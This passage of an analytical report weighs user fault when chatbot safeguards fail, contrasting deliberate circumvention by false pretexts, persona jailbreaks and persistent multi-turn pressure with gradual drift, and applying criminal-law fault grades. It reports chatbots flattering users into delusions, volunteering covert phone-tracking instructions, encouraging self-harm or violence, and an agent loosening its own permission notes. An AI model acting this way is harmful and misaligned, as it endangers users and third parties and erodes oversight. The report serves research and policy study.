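# Deliberate Circumvention and Gradual Drift: Grading User Fault When AI Safeguards Fail

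## What is the difference between attacking a safeguard and drifting past it?

Companies that offer AI chatbots fit them with safeguards meant to stop the chatbots from giving harmful help. Safeguards can fail because a user worked to defeat them, or because a long conversation gradually led to harmful help that the user never set out to get. Courts, regulators and the companies now have to decide whether to treat the two cases differently.

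Two invented conversations show the difference. Colin asks a chatbot how to put a hidden tracking app on his former girlfriend's phone, and the chatbot refuses. He opens a new chat, says he trains police officers to recognise stalking software, and asks for a demonstration on that make of phone, which the chatbot provides. Ruth asks the same chatbot how she and her husband can share their locations on a hiking trip, then keeps using the chat for other things. Over three weeks she mentions that her husband has been coming home late, and the chatbot agrees that this sounds evasive. She raises more worries, and it agrees with those too. One night, without being asked, it offers to walk her through setting up an app he would never notice, and it gives her the same instructions it gave Colin.

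### Safeguard, circumvention, gradual drift

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several in ChatGPT. The company trains the model (the program underneath the chatbot) not to give self-harm instructions, and uses classifiers, programs that label text, to block replies that slip past the training. ChatGPT also refers suicidal users to crisis lines, and human staff review users who seem to be planning to hurt others. Account rules and bans are safeguards too. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines "misuse safeguards" more narrowly, as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. That definition fits Colin's case but fits Ruth's badly, since she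 was not trying to elicit anything.

A user circumvents a safeguard by knowingly trying to get past it, whatever they want the output for. Colin's invented job is an example. A truthful explanation is harder to classify. Suppose a nurse asks about fatal doses of a drug, is refused, and replies that she is writing a safety protocol for her ward. Like Colin, she wants an answer that the chatbot has declined to give. But if her reply is true, she is supplying a fact that the safeguard needed to work properly, and it makes little sense to call that circumvention. The same reply would be circumvention if it came from someone who was not a nurse.

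Honest users often have reason to explain themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations that opened with harmful-looking questions asked for innocent reasons. The 14 models tested met 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's innocent need in the first reply, compared with 25.1% to 72.1% when the user gave the reason at the outset. It is therefore normal for a user to offer a new reason after a refusal, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

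Gradual drift is the movement of a conversation, over many turns or sessions, into harmful content that the user did not set out to obtain. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) separates three routes by which a model ended up behaving badly in its case studies: a single jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model drop its restrictions), a user who slowly escalated over a long conversation, and a conversation that went wrong on its own because of its content. A user who escalates on purpose is circumventing the safeguard, however slowly they do it, so only the third route counts as drift when grading fault.

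### What is it that drifts?

Researchers use "drift" for at least three different things, and Ruth's story contains all of them.

Drift can mean a change of topic. *PrivDrift* (2026) uses "topic drift" in this sense. Its test dialogues contain a user's secret, followed by unrelated tasks and a final probe for the secret. Ruth's chat went from hiking to her marriage, which is fine because most long conversations change subject.

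*Drift No More?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can shift: "context drift", where it loses or garbles relevant information from earlier in the conversation, and "alignment drift", where it departs from the policies or values its makers intended. Alignment drift is the kind that matters for safeguards. Lu and colleagues looked for something close to it by having one AI model play the user in conversations with three openly available models. They ran 100 conversations per subject area, each up to 15 turns long, and measured how far the tested model's internal activity strayed from its default helpful-assistant character. The models stayed close to the default when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, without a jailbreak. A shift in internal activity does not necessarily produce a harmful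 answer, and a separate test found only a moderate link between the two, but the result shows that a model can shift away from its default without anyone deliberately pushing it.

The user's beliefs can also shift. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, read 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and markers of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing, appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The researchers chose these cases because they went badly, so the sample doesn't show how common such spirals are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real-world chatbot use, is a better guide to frequency. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations,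 which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Distortion that had taken hold was rarer, at 0.048%.

Some people whose beliefs drifted this far were ill to begin with, but drifting this far does not show that a person was careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs on new evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, and in simulation even this user can spiral. The chatbot need not state anything false, since a selection of facts that all support one conclusion can be enough. Because the modelled user is idealised, the result shows only that spiraling without carelessness is possible.

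*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used real logs of more than 390,000 messages from 19 participants to trace how users and chatbots influence each other during a spiral. Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a longer-lasting effect on users. The largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On that account, Ruth may well have planted the suspicion, but the chatbot's replies did the most to sustain it. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) replayed conversation histories from 18 affected users to current chatbots and found that they still produce the behaviours typical of these spirals.

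### Two questions about intent

People who ask whether a user "meant it" are usually asking both whether the user meant to get past the safeguard and whether the user meant to cause the harm. The two answers can differ, which gives four combinations.

| | Meant the harm | Did not mean the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Meant to get past the safeguard** | The attacker: Colin, with his invented job | The tester: someone who tries a known trick to see whether it still works |
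| **Did not mean to get past it** | The plain asker: someone who wants to swindle an uncle and simply requests the letter | The drifting user: Ruth, when the chatbot made its offer |

Most safety rules are aimed at attackers, who have good reason to use tricks. When Lu and colleagues put harmful questions directly to their three models, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When they first told the model to play a character likely to comply, between 65.3% and 88.5% were harmful.

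Even the low figures in that comparison are above zero, so somebody with a harmful aim can sometimes get an answer just by asking. OpenAI has acknowledged that one way this happens in ChatGPT is that a classifier underestimates how serious the content is and lets it through. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024 for breaking its usage policies, among them scammers and efforts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. The count does not separate networks that had to defeat a safeguard from those that just asked.

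Testers probably far outnumber attackers, though the evidence is weak. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in Britain in mid-2024. Of the 338 who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 231 had tried at least once to get the refused answer anyway, which Grosse and Ebert put at about 28% of the sample. Their motives split almost evenly between exploring the system's limits, entertainment, and wanting a particular piece of information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Some may have had harmful aims, since few people would confess one in a survey and "wanting information" could cover one. The question also included people like the nurse; one respondent said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Even so, the survey suggests that trying to get round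 a refusal is not good evidence of intent to harm.

The companies' rules nonetheless forbid it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, separately prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", alongside violence, weapons and fraud. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails intentionally "without prior authorization", so a tester can break either company's rules without intending harm.

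Much writing on AI risk distinguishes only between good and bad intent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for someone), sorts harm by whether the agent's operator was benign or malicious. An expert survey summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* likewise separates malicious use, malfunctions and wider harms to society. These divisions suit their original purposes, but as a guide to fault they have no proper place for the tester, who defeats the safeguard deliberately but without malice. They also make it easy to infer "he meant the harm" from "he tricked the chatbot", or "she is innocent" from "she used no tricks". The second inference fails for the plain asker, who used no tricks but is not innocent.

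The grid is harder to apply when a person's intent changes over time. A lawsuit reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If that is right, she may have formed an intention to kill during the conversations, and her place on the grid depends on the date. Ruth's case raises a milder form of the same problem, because if she reads the offer and installs the app, she means the harm from then on. Suicide is also hard to place, and the Raine litigation, over a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died, depends partly on it. A person who wants to die intends the result, but hardly in the way a swindler does. The term "meant" is also crude, since American criminal law recognises four grades of fault, from aiming at a result to failing to notice a risk.

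### Who is involved, and what they have to decide

This report refers to four parties throughout. The user is the person in the conversation. The developer is the company that builds the model and, unless someone else is named, also offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a company that offers a product built on a model, whether or not it built the model. For example, a firm might sell a homework tutor that runs on another company's system. The victim is whoever is harmed. Contracts may use these terms differently. Anthropic's policy, for example, calls anyone who submits inputs a "user", including deployers.

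Colin's former girlfriend and Ruth's husband never wrote to the chatbot, but in other cases the victim is the user. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In such cases, any blame for the user's conduct falls on the person who was hurt, or on the family.

Fault could matter to three decisions. The first is which uses the company forbids and which requests the model answers. The second is how the company watches conversations and responds, whether with a warning, a ban, an offer of help or a call to the police. The third is who pays once someone has suffered a loss. This third decision is pressing, given the eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs reviewed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and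 Hendrix, 2026).

A single answer need not serve all three, partly because the people deciding know different things. A model replying to Colin has only his words and cannot check whether he trains police officers. The company's staff can look at more. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers assess flagged conversations in context, along with any pattern over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A court can also hear witnesses. Mistakes also have different consequences. A genuine police trainer whom the chatbot turns away loses an afternoon, whereas a wrongful ban can cut someone off from a tool they work with, and a wrongful judgment can leave an injured person without compensation.

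The decisions also have different aims, so the user's intent matters more to some than to others. Instructions for secretly tracking an adult endanger Ruth's husband as much as Colin's former girlfriend, so a model has reason to withhold them in both conversations, whatever either user intended. Closing Colin's account might stop him from trying again, but closing Ruth's would punish her for advice she hadn't asked for and leave her alone with a suspicion the chatbot had helped create. If her husband later sues, her intent may affect her share of the blame but make little difference to whether the company should have released a chatbot that volunteers such advice.

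The separation is imperfect because a model's reply can itself depend on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to read an ordinary-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and to refuse when the combination looks dangerous. A model trained that way already makes a rough judgment about the user's state of mind, within seconds and with nobody to question.

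## How do safeguards fail when nobody is attacking them?

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a user who mentions suicide and keeps talking, without trying to trick the chatbot. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

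OpenAI did not explain why this happens. Nobody has a complete account yet, but later research has made the main steps fairly clear.

### How earlier messages shape later replies

Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model writes a reply that suits this text, which engineers call the context. When Ruth writes in the third week, the context includes her remark that her husband has been coming home late and the chatbot's reply that this sounded evasive.

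Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that developers mostly train models on short examples of harmful requests and grade each reply separately. A model therefore gets plenty of practice at refusing a stranger who asks for stalking software, but much less at noticing when a user who has talked about marital worries for three weeks ends up asking for the same thing.

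Sycophancy then adds to the drift. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The researchers noticed that chatbots often did both, rephrasing a thought, extending it a little, and telling the user how important it was. Each such reply stays in the context, where a guess the chatbot has endorsed looks much like an established fact.

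*The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the model's replies also tend to agree with its earlier ones. Salmani and Lewis likewise suggest that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, though their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. In Ruth's chat, once the chatbot has called the lateness evasive, saying that her husband is hiding something is a small step, and offering a way to find out is another.

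Sometimes the model never refuses because it does not notice the danger. OpenAI's August 2025 statement describes someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. A long conversation can make a model's safeguards less reliable, but the model also needs the earlier messages to recognise danger, so OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to read requests in light of them.

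### Which conversations pull a model away

In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that models left their default assistant character during therapy-like and philosophical talk. To look for the cause, they tested how well the meaning of each of 15,000 user messages from those conversations predicted the model's internal state during its next reply. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that state. Models moved away from the default character when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded to know what they experienced, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional pain. Requests for checklists, edits, technical explanations and practical instructions kept them in it.

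Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This makes it less likely that safeguards simply wear out with use, since the previous position would then matter a great deal. The shift can also reverse. In one test, they told Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, to play a broker of insider-trading tips, and it answered a series of unethical questions in character. A run of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

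Conversation length may matter mostly because of how it affects the user. Someone who is frightened or lonely may not start by describing their worst troubles. They may do so only after twenty sympathetic replies, and then write the kind of message that makes a model drift furthest. Lu and colleagues' finding is compatible with this, since they note that each user message depends on the conversation before it.

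In the case studies, one simulated user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to treat it as an emergency. None of the three models in the study was among the most capable of its time, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

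### What happened to real users

The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had real beliefs and relationships at stake. Their logs contain 4,761 conversations, most with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months, so a spiral could continue across hundreds of separate chats.

Attachment seems to have been self-reinforcing. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic messages from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This correlation could arise because people who are already attached to a chatbot both write such messages and stay longer. Moore and colleagues suggest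 that safeguards on these topics may weaken over many turns, which fits the data but isn't the only explanation.

The chatbots were also unreliable in a crisis. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged the violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%, but either way they encouraged violence at least as often as they discouraged it. These totals don't separate early replies from late ones, so we can't tell from them whether the safeguards decayed or were poor from the start.

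*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI, cites the study for the claim that users endorsed delusions in 15% of their messages, while ChatGPT endorsed them in 30% of its own. That ratio is consistent with the chatbot amplifying what users brought to it. However, the article places the comparison beside estimates for ChatGPT's entire weekly traffic, which the study's 19 users do not represent.

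One participant's log contains both drift and circumvention. The user repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with the chatbot and asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the text it wrote into chat after chat, and the chatbot replied that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". As the user circumvented the safeguards, the chatbot drew them into a delusion they probably had not sought.

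### When the system takes notes

Ruth's chatbot had only one long chat to work from. Other products store information about a user and load it into later sessions, so drift can carry over from one session to the next. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenClaw, an AI agent that keeps notes about its user and about how it should behave. They call the problem "unintended long-term state poisoning". The agent records a preference that applies to one task as a general rule. Suppose a user in a hurry tells the agent to book a restaurant without checking back. If the agent notes that this user dislikes being asked for confirmation, it may pay an invoice next month without asking.

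The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 24-turn conversations of everyday assistance, in English and Chinese, with no attack in them. They made four more versions of each, adding to every version one malicious instruction disguised as material such as a web page or a note from a tool. The full set of 350 therefore has 70 routine conversations and 280 with a planted instruction. After each conversation, they examined what the agent had changed in its files. Their "Harm Score" rises when the changes loosen permission requirements, widen the use of tools, or let the agent skip checks, and changes to the most important files count for more.

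| Model running the agent | Harm Score, routine conversation | Harm Score, four versions with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 to 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 to 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 to 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 to 4.96 |

For all four models, the routine score lies within the range for the attacked versions. Each attacked version contains the whole routine conversation, so the comparison shows that the planted instruction added little to changes the agent was already making, not that ordinary chat is as dangerous as an attack. The score also measures only what the agent wrote down and leaves out what it did next. However, Xu and colleagues found the same problem when they started from real users' interactions, so GPT-5.4's scripts can't be the whole explanation.

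They also tested a remedy in which a separate model reviews each change to the notes and reverses the dangerous ones. This brought the scores close to zero, but it also produced a high rate of false alarms.

### What OpenAI has done since

A week after its August 2025 statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In October, it published its first figures on long conversations in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It tested its latest models on long conversations based on real situations, chosen because they were likely to make a model fail, and estimated that the models stayed over 95% reliable. Because the cases were deliberately hard, the failure rate should be lower in ordinary use. But "reliable"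 here means compliant with OpenAI's own standards, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

By May 2026 OpenAI had also begun using stored information as a safeguard. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations if a serious risk appears. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory. In its tests of long single conversations, the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the default model's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

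OpenAI did not publish the baseline rates for these gains, so outsiders can't work out how often ChatGPT still fails. The October and May figures also don't form a trend, because a success rate can't rise by 50% from a base of 95%. The later tests were presumably harder or measured something else.

Independent evidence also points to progress. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. They still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay, where it is harder to tell whether anyone is in danger.

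### When the user keeps pushing

Salmani and Lewis studied a user who keeps pursuing a harmful aim without the special tricks that jailbreak research usually examines. They tested three open models with two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier labelled every message safe or unsafe.

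Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply, only 38% to 61% were. The researchers also ran 2,500 longer conversations for each model and request, and in those, 15% to 44% of replies were safe by the 51st. Persistence alone was enough to cause the decline, most of which had happened by the sixth reply.

By contrast, the classifier tended to label more of the attacker's messages safe as the conversations went on. After the first 30 or 40 messages, the share labelled safe stayed near or above half for much of the time. Yet the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history affects the replies, since milder messages should otherwise have brought safer answers. They add that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful aim. For example, a request to continue may be harmful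 if it follows a page of weapons advice.

This need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' result that the latest message predicts most of the model's state. They measured internal activity, while Salmani and Lewis measured the safety of answers, and the two are only moderately related. The latest message also left between 23% and 47% of the variation unexplained, so earlier messages could still matter.

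The attack experiment has no comparison group of innocent users who talk for just as long, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from conversation length and how much from pressure. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone is responsible.

### One weakness or several?

Late in a conversation, an attack and a gradual drift can look much the same. Both can be long and consist largely of messages that seem harmless one at a time, and in both the model's earlier concessions remain in the context when it writes the next reply. Both can also involve fiction. Attackers ask models to play characters, and one of Moore and colleagues' participants began by generating stories and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

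The beginnings are easier to tell apart. Salmani and Lewis's simulated attacker has the same goal throughout, asks for it immediately, and continues after a refusal. Ruth starts with a hiking trip and is never refused, and the chatbot is the first to mention the hidden app. But a patient attacker could also start with a hiking trip. None of these experiments compared patient attackers with drifting users, so they don't show how often anyone could distinguish the two from the messages alone.

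Simulation limits the comparison further. Lu and colleagues, Salmani and Lewis, and Transluce all used AI models to play the user, and Xu and colleagues relied mainly on scripted conversations. This lets researchers run thousands of dangerous conversations without endangering anyone, but the user's intention is whatever the researchers wrote into the instructions. Researchers can use such experiments to study how a model responds to a pattern of messages, but not how a person's intention forms or changes in response to the model. Moore and colleagues' logs do include people who changed, but they cover only people who had come to harm and have no comparison group.

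The best evidence that jailbreaks and gradual drift share a weakness is that one fix helped with both. Lu and colleagues built a control that pushes a model's internal activity back to the edge of the normal range whenever it strays too far from the model's assistant character. In two models, this cut harmful answers to character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of measured ability. When they replayed their drift case studies with the control on, Qwen responded cautiously to the delusional user and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. Both failures therefore probably occur partly because training gives a model its assistant character without fixing it firmly in place. The evidence is weaker for drift because it comes from a few replayed conversations in which the user's messages stayed the same even though the model's replies had improved.

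Other failures have separate causes. An agent that turns a passing preference into a permanent rule has a note-taking problem, which a firmer character might not fix. A model that takes a sleepless driver's boast for a joke has failed to recognise a danger, and better resistance to pressure would not help. Developers therefore have reason to test for these failures separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists its multi-turn jailbreak tests under robustness and its simulated mental-health conversations under health, although the latter also use "adversarial" simulated users. A good result on the jailbreak tests would be encouraging for someone in Ruth's position, but it wouldn't show that the model can tell when a conversation like hers has become dangerous.

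## How would criminal law grade the user's state of mind?

The four grades of fault in American criminal law can decide how long a person spends in prison. They come from the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model criminal laws completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. The code has no force until a legislature adopts it, but Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) count 34 states that have adopted it or drawn heavily on it in *The Language of Mens Rea*. The New Hampshire General Court's statute, *General Requirements of Culpability*, uses the same four terms.

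A chatbot's involvement changes little for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares the chatbot to a human accomplice, whose help would not reduce the main offender's guilt. Cases are harder when the user set out to do something else.

### Three kinds of element, four grades

An offence consists of elements, the facts a prosecutor has to prove. Under the Code, an element can be the person's conduct, a circumstance that exists when they act, or a result they cause. In an invented offence of injuring a police officer, striking someone is the conduct, the victim's job is the circumstance, and the injury is the result. Each element has its own mental state, and the states can differ. A man might strike a stranger on purpose with no idea that the stranger is an officer.

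The *Model Penal Code* defines the grades slightly differently for results and circumstances:

| Grade | As to a result | As to a circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Causing it is the person's "conscious object" | The person is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists |
| **Knowledge** | The person is aware that it is practically certain to follow | The person is aware that it exists |
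| **Recklessness** | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will follow | The person consciously disregards such a risk that it exists |
| **Negligence** | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not |

A reckless person notices the risk, while a negligent person does not. Both grades require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse is not enough. Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no grade, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only if a statute says so.

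### One conversation, five states of mind

Suppose Martin asks a chatbot how to produce a lot of smoke from household materials, and it refuses. He then falsely says he is writing a novel in which a character does this, and the chatbot gives him instructions. That evening he sets off a smoke device in the stairwell of an office building. Leila, who works there, breathes the smoke and is hospitalized.

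If Martin has a grudge against Leila and wants to hurt her, he acts with purpose. He does so even if he thinks the smoke will probably disperse before it reaches her, because the definition of purpose sets no minimum probability of harm.

Now suppose he has no grudge and only wants dramatic footage. He knows that Leila is upstairs, that she has severe asthma, and that the stairwell is her only way out. He would be glad if she escaped unhurt, but he acts with knowledge because he is practically certain that she won't.

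In a reckless version, he has read the warning in the chatbot's instructions that the smoke could injure anyone in an enclosed space. He sees a light upstairs, decides that whoever is up there will probably be fine, and goes ahead.

Martin is negligent if it never occurs to him that someone might be in an office building at six on a weekday evening. A jury would have to decide whether this oversight was a gross deviation from reasonable care or an ordinary mistake.

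Finally, suppose the owner has lent him the building and told him it is empty. He searches every floor, locks the doors and puts up signs. Leila then uses a key to enter through a side door that nobody had mentioned. If his precautions were reasonable, he has no culpable state of mind about her injury.

Martin told the chatbot the same lie in all five versions, each time to get past the refusal, so we can't use that purpose to work out which version is true. The lie does make it a little harder to believe that the risk never occurred to him, since someone who invents a cover story has probably realised that the request looks dangerous. But, as Grosse and Ebert's survey suggested, it is weak evidence that he wanted to hurt anyone.

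The grade would matter even more if Leila had died. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) gives the Colorado sentences of the time. A knowing killing was second-degree murder, with a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison. A reckless killing was manslaughter, with two to six years, and the judge could decide against prison altogether. Martin's sentence could therefore depend on whether he was practically certain that Leila would die or merely aware of a serious risk. Other countries draw this line differently. Under German law, for example, a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts it acts intentionally, but a person who trusts that it won't happen does not.

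A legislature could also punish the lie itself. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes offences of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. Depending on how it was drafted, such an offence could apply to Martin in all five versions, including the one in which he took every reasonable precaution, and to a tester who never used the answer. There may be good reasons to punish risky conduct before anyone gets hurt, but a conviction would not prove anything about Martin's attitude to Leila.

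### Choosing not to know

Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone avoids finding out facts that would make their conduct a crime. Just Security notes that American prosecutors can use it to establish a guilty state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* covers much the same cases by treating a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not.

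Suppose Martin notices a coat and a handbag in the lobby and decides not to look upstairs, because he would have to cancel his filming if he found someone. Leila's presence is an existing fact, so his awareness of a high probability that she is there counts as knowledge. Her injury is a result, and under the Code he causes a result knowingly only if he is aware that it is practically certain. Martin may therefore know that Leila is there but be only reckless about hurting her.

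The exception for actual belief matters a great deal for gradual drift, because weeks of agreement from a chatbot can lead a user to sincerely believe something false. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her that her husband's consent to location sharing on the hiking trip also covers the hidden app. If she believes it, she does not know that she is tracking him without consent, however foolish the belief. She could still be reckless or negligent about whether he consented, and her guilt would then depend on the grade of fault the offence requires.

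The outcome would probably be different if the chatbot told her that wives have a legal right to track their husbands. She would then be mistaken about the law, which is rarely a defence under the Code. The main exception covers people who reasonably rely on an official statement, such as a statute, a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible public officer, and a chatbot's legal advice is not an official statement.

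A refusal doesn't make a user wilfully blind either. Chatbots refuse many innocent requests, so a user who is refused learns only that the system classed the request as risky, not that some particular fact is probably true. A specific warning, like the one about enclosed spaces that Martin read, is much better evidence of what the user knew.

### When a state of mind changes during the conversation

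Criminal law considers a person's state of mind at the time of the act, so a court has to decide which act it is judging. In Ruth's case, this would normally be installing the app. The three weeks of chat help explain how she came to install it. But if she installs it knowing that her husband hasn't agreed, having begun by asking about a hiking trip does not lower the grade of her fault.

Before that point, she has probably done nothing criminal. The *Model Penal Code* requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. Reading an offer she didn't ask for is neither. Under the Code, possessing something illegal counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained it, or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. A user whose chatbot unexpectedly produced an unlawful image would therefore have some time to delete it.

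Suppose Ruth writes, "If he's late again on Friday, I'll put it on his phone," and downloads the app. The Code treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Her husband being late would not remove the harm of secret tracking. If an offence required a purpose to track him, she could already have that purpose before Friday, even if she thought she was undecided.

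A user becomes reckless when they become aware of a substantial risk and carry on. *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security recounts, shows how warnings can establish that awareness. Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. Neighbours and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she had admitted she was not strong enough to control them. The California Supreme Court held that the mental state for this kind of murder required awareness that she was endangering someone's life.

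A chatbot's warnings could serve the same purpose, but only if they were reasonably consistent. Knoller's neighbours did not later reassure her about the dogs, but a chatbot may warn a user on Monday and encourage the same plan on Thursday. By then the user may sincerely believe that the danger has passed.

AI agents complicate the timing further because they may do the harmful act while the user is asleep. Krook considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal and finds that it has committed a crime to reach it. This user had neither purpose nor knowledge, and was reckless only if they had noticed a substantial risk of something like this. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of any mental state, for risks that are common knowledge. That would cover users who hadn't noticed such a risk, but it would no longer distinguish a user who exploits an agent's recklessness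 from one who is surprised by it. The Code allows strict liability for minor offences, or where a legislature has plainly chosen it.

### Users who are ill, young or suicidal

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young Englishman with a mental illness, told a chatbot companion on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." He later scaled a wall into royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

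Chail's illness and the encouragement help explain his purpose, but neither means he lacked one. American law mostly deals with illness through separate rules. Most states excuse people whose mental illness kept them from understanding that what they did was wrong. Many also allow some form of diminished-capacity argument, which claims that a mental condition prevented the defendant from forming the state of mind the offence requires.

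A delusion can change the grade if it prevents a person from knowing what he is doing, but not if it only gives him a motive. A man who attacks a figure in his hallway because he believes it is a machine does not know that he is attacking a person. If he instead attacks his neighbour because he believes the neighbour is controlling his thoughts, he knows whom he is attacking and still means to hurt him, so he would have to rely on the insanity rules.

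Negligence is harder to judge in a delusional spiral. The standard is what a reasonable person who knew the same circumstances as the user would have noticed. The *Model Penal Code* does not specify how far a court should take account of three weeks of flattery and selective evidence. The simulation described earlier is a reason to consider them, because even an ideally rational user could spiral in it. If careful reasoning does not reliably protect people, failing to notice the drift is not necessarily a gross deviation from reasonable care.

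Children can also act with purpose. A 13-year-old who falsely says a question is for a school story may fully intend to get past a refusal but have little idea what the answer could do. Age matters more for recklessness and negligence, which depend on whether someone noticed a risk or should have. Most states also send most young offenders to juvenile courts, which put more weight on rehabilitation than adult courts do.

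The grades are least useful for suicidal users, because they rank blame for crimes and American law generally no longer treats suicide as a crime. A suicidal user who presents a question about suicide methods as fiction to get an answer intends both to get around the safeguard and to die. That user would receive the highest grade, purpose, for both, but here a high grade indicates how much danger the user is in rather than how much punishment they deserve.

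### Can ordinary people tell the grades apart?

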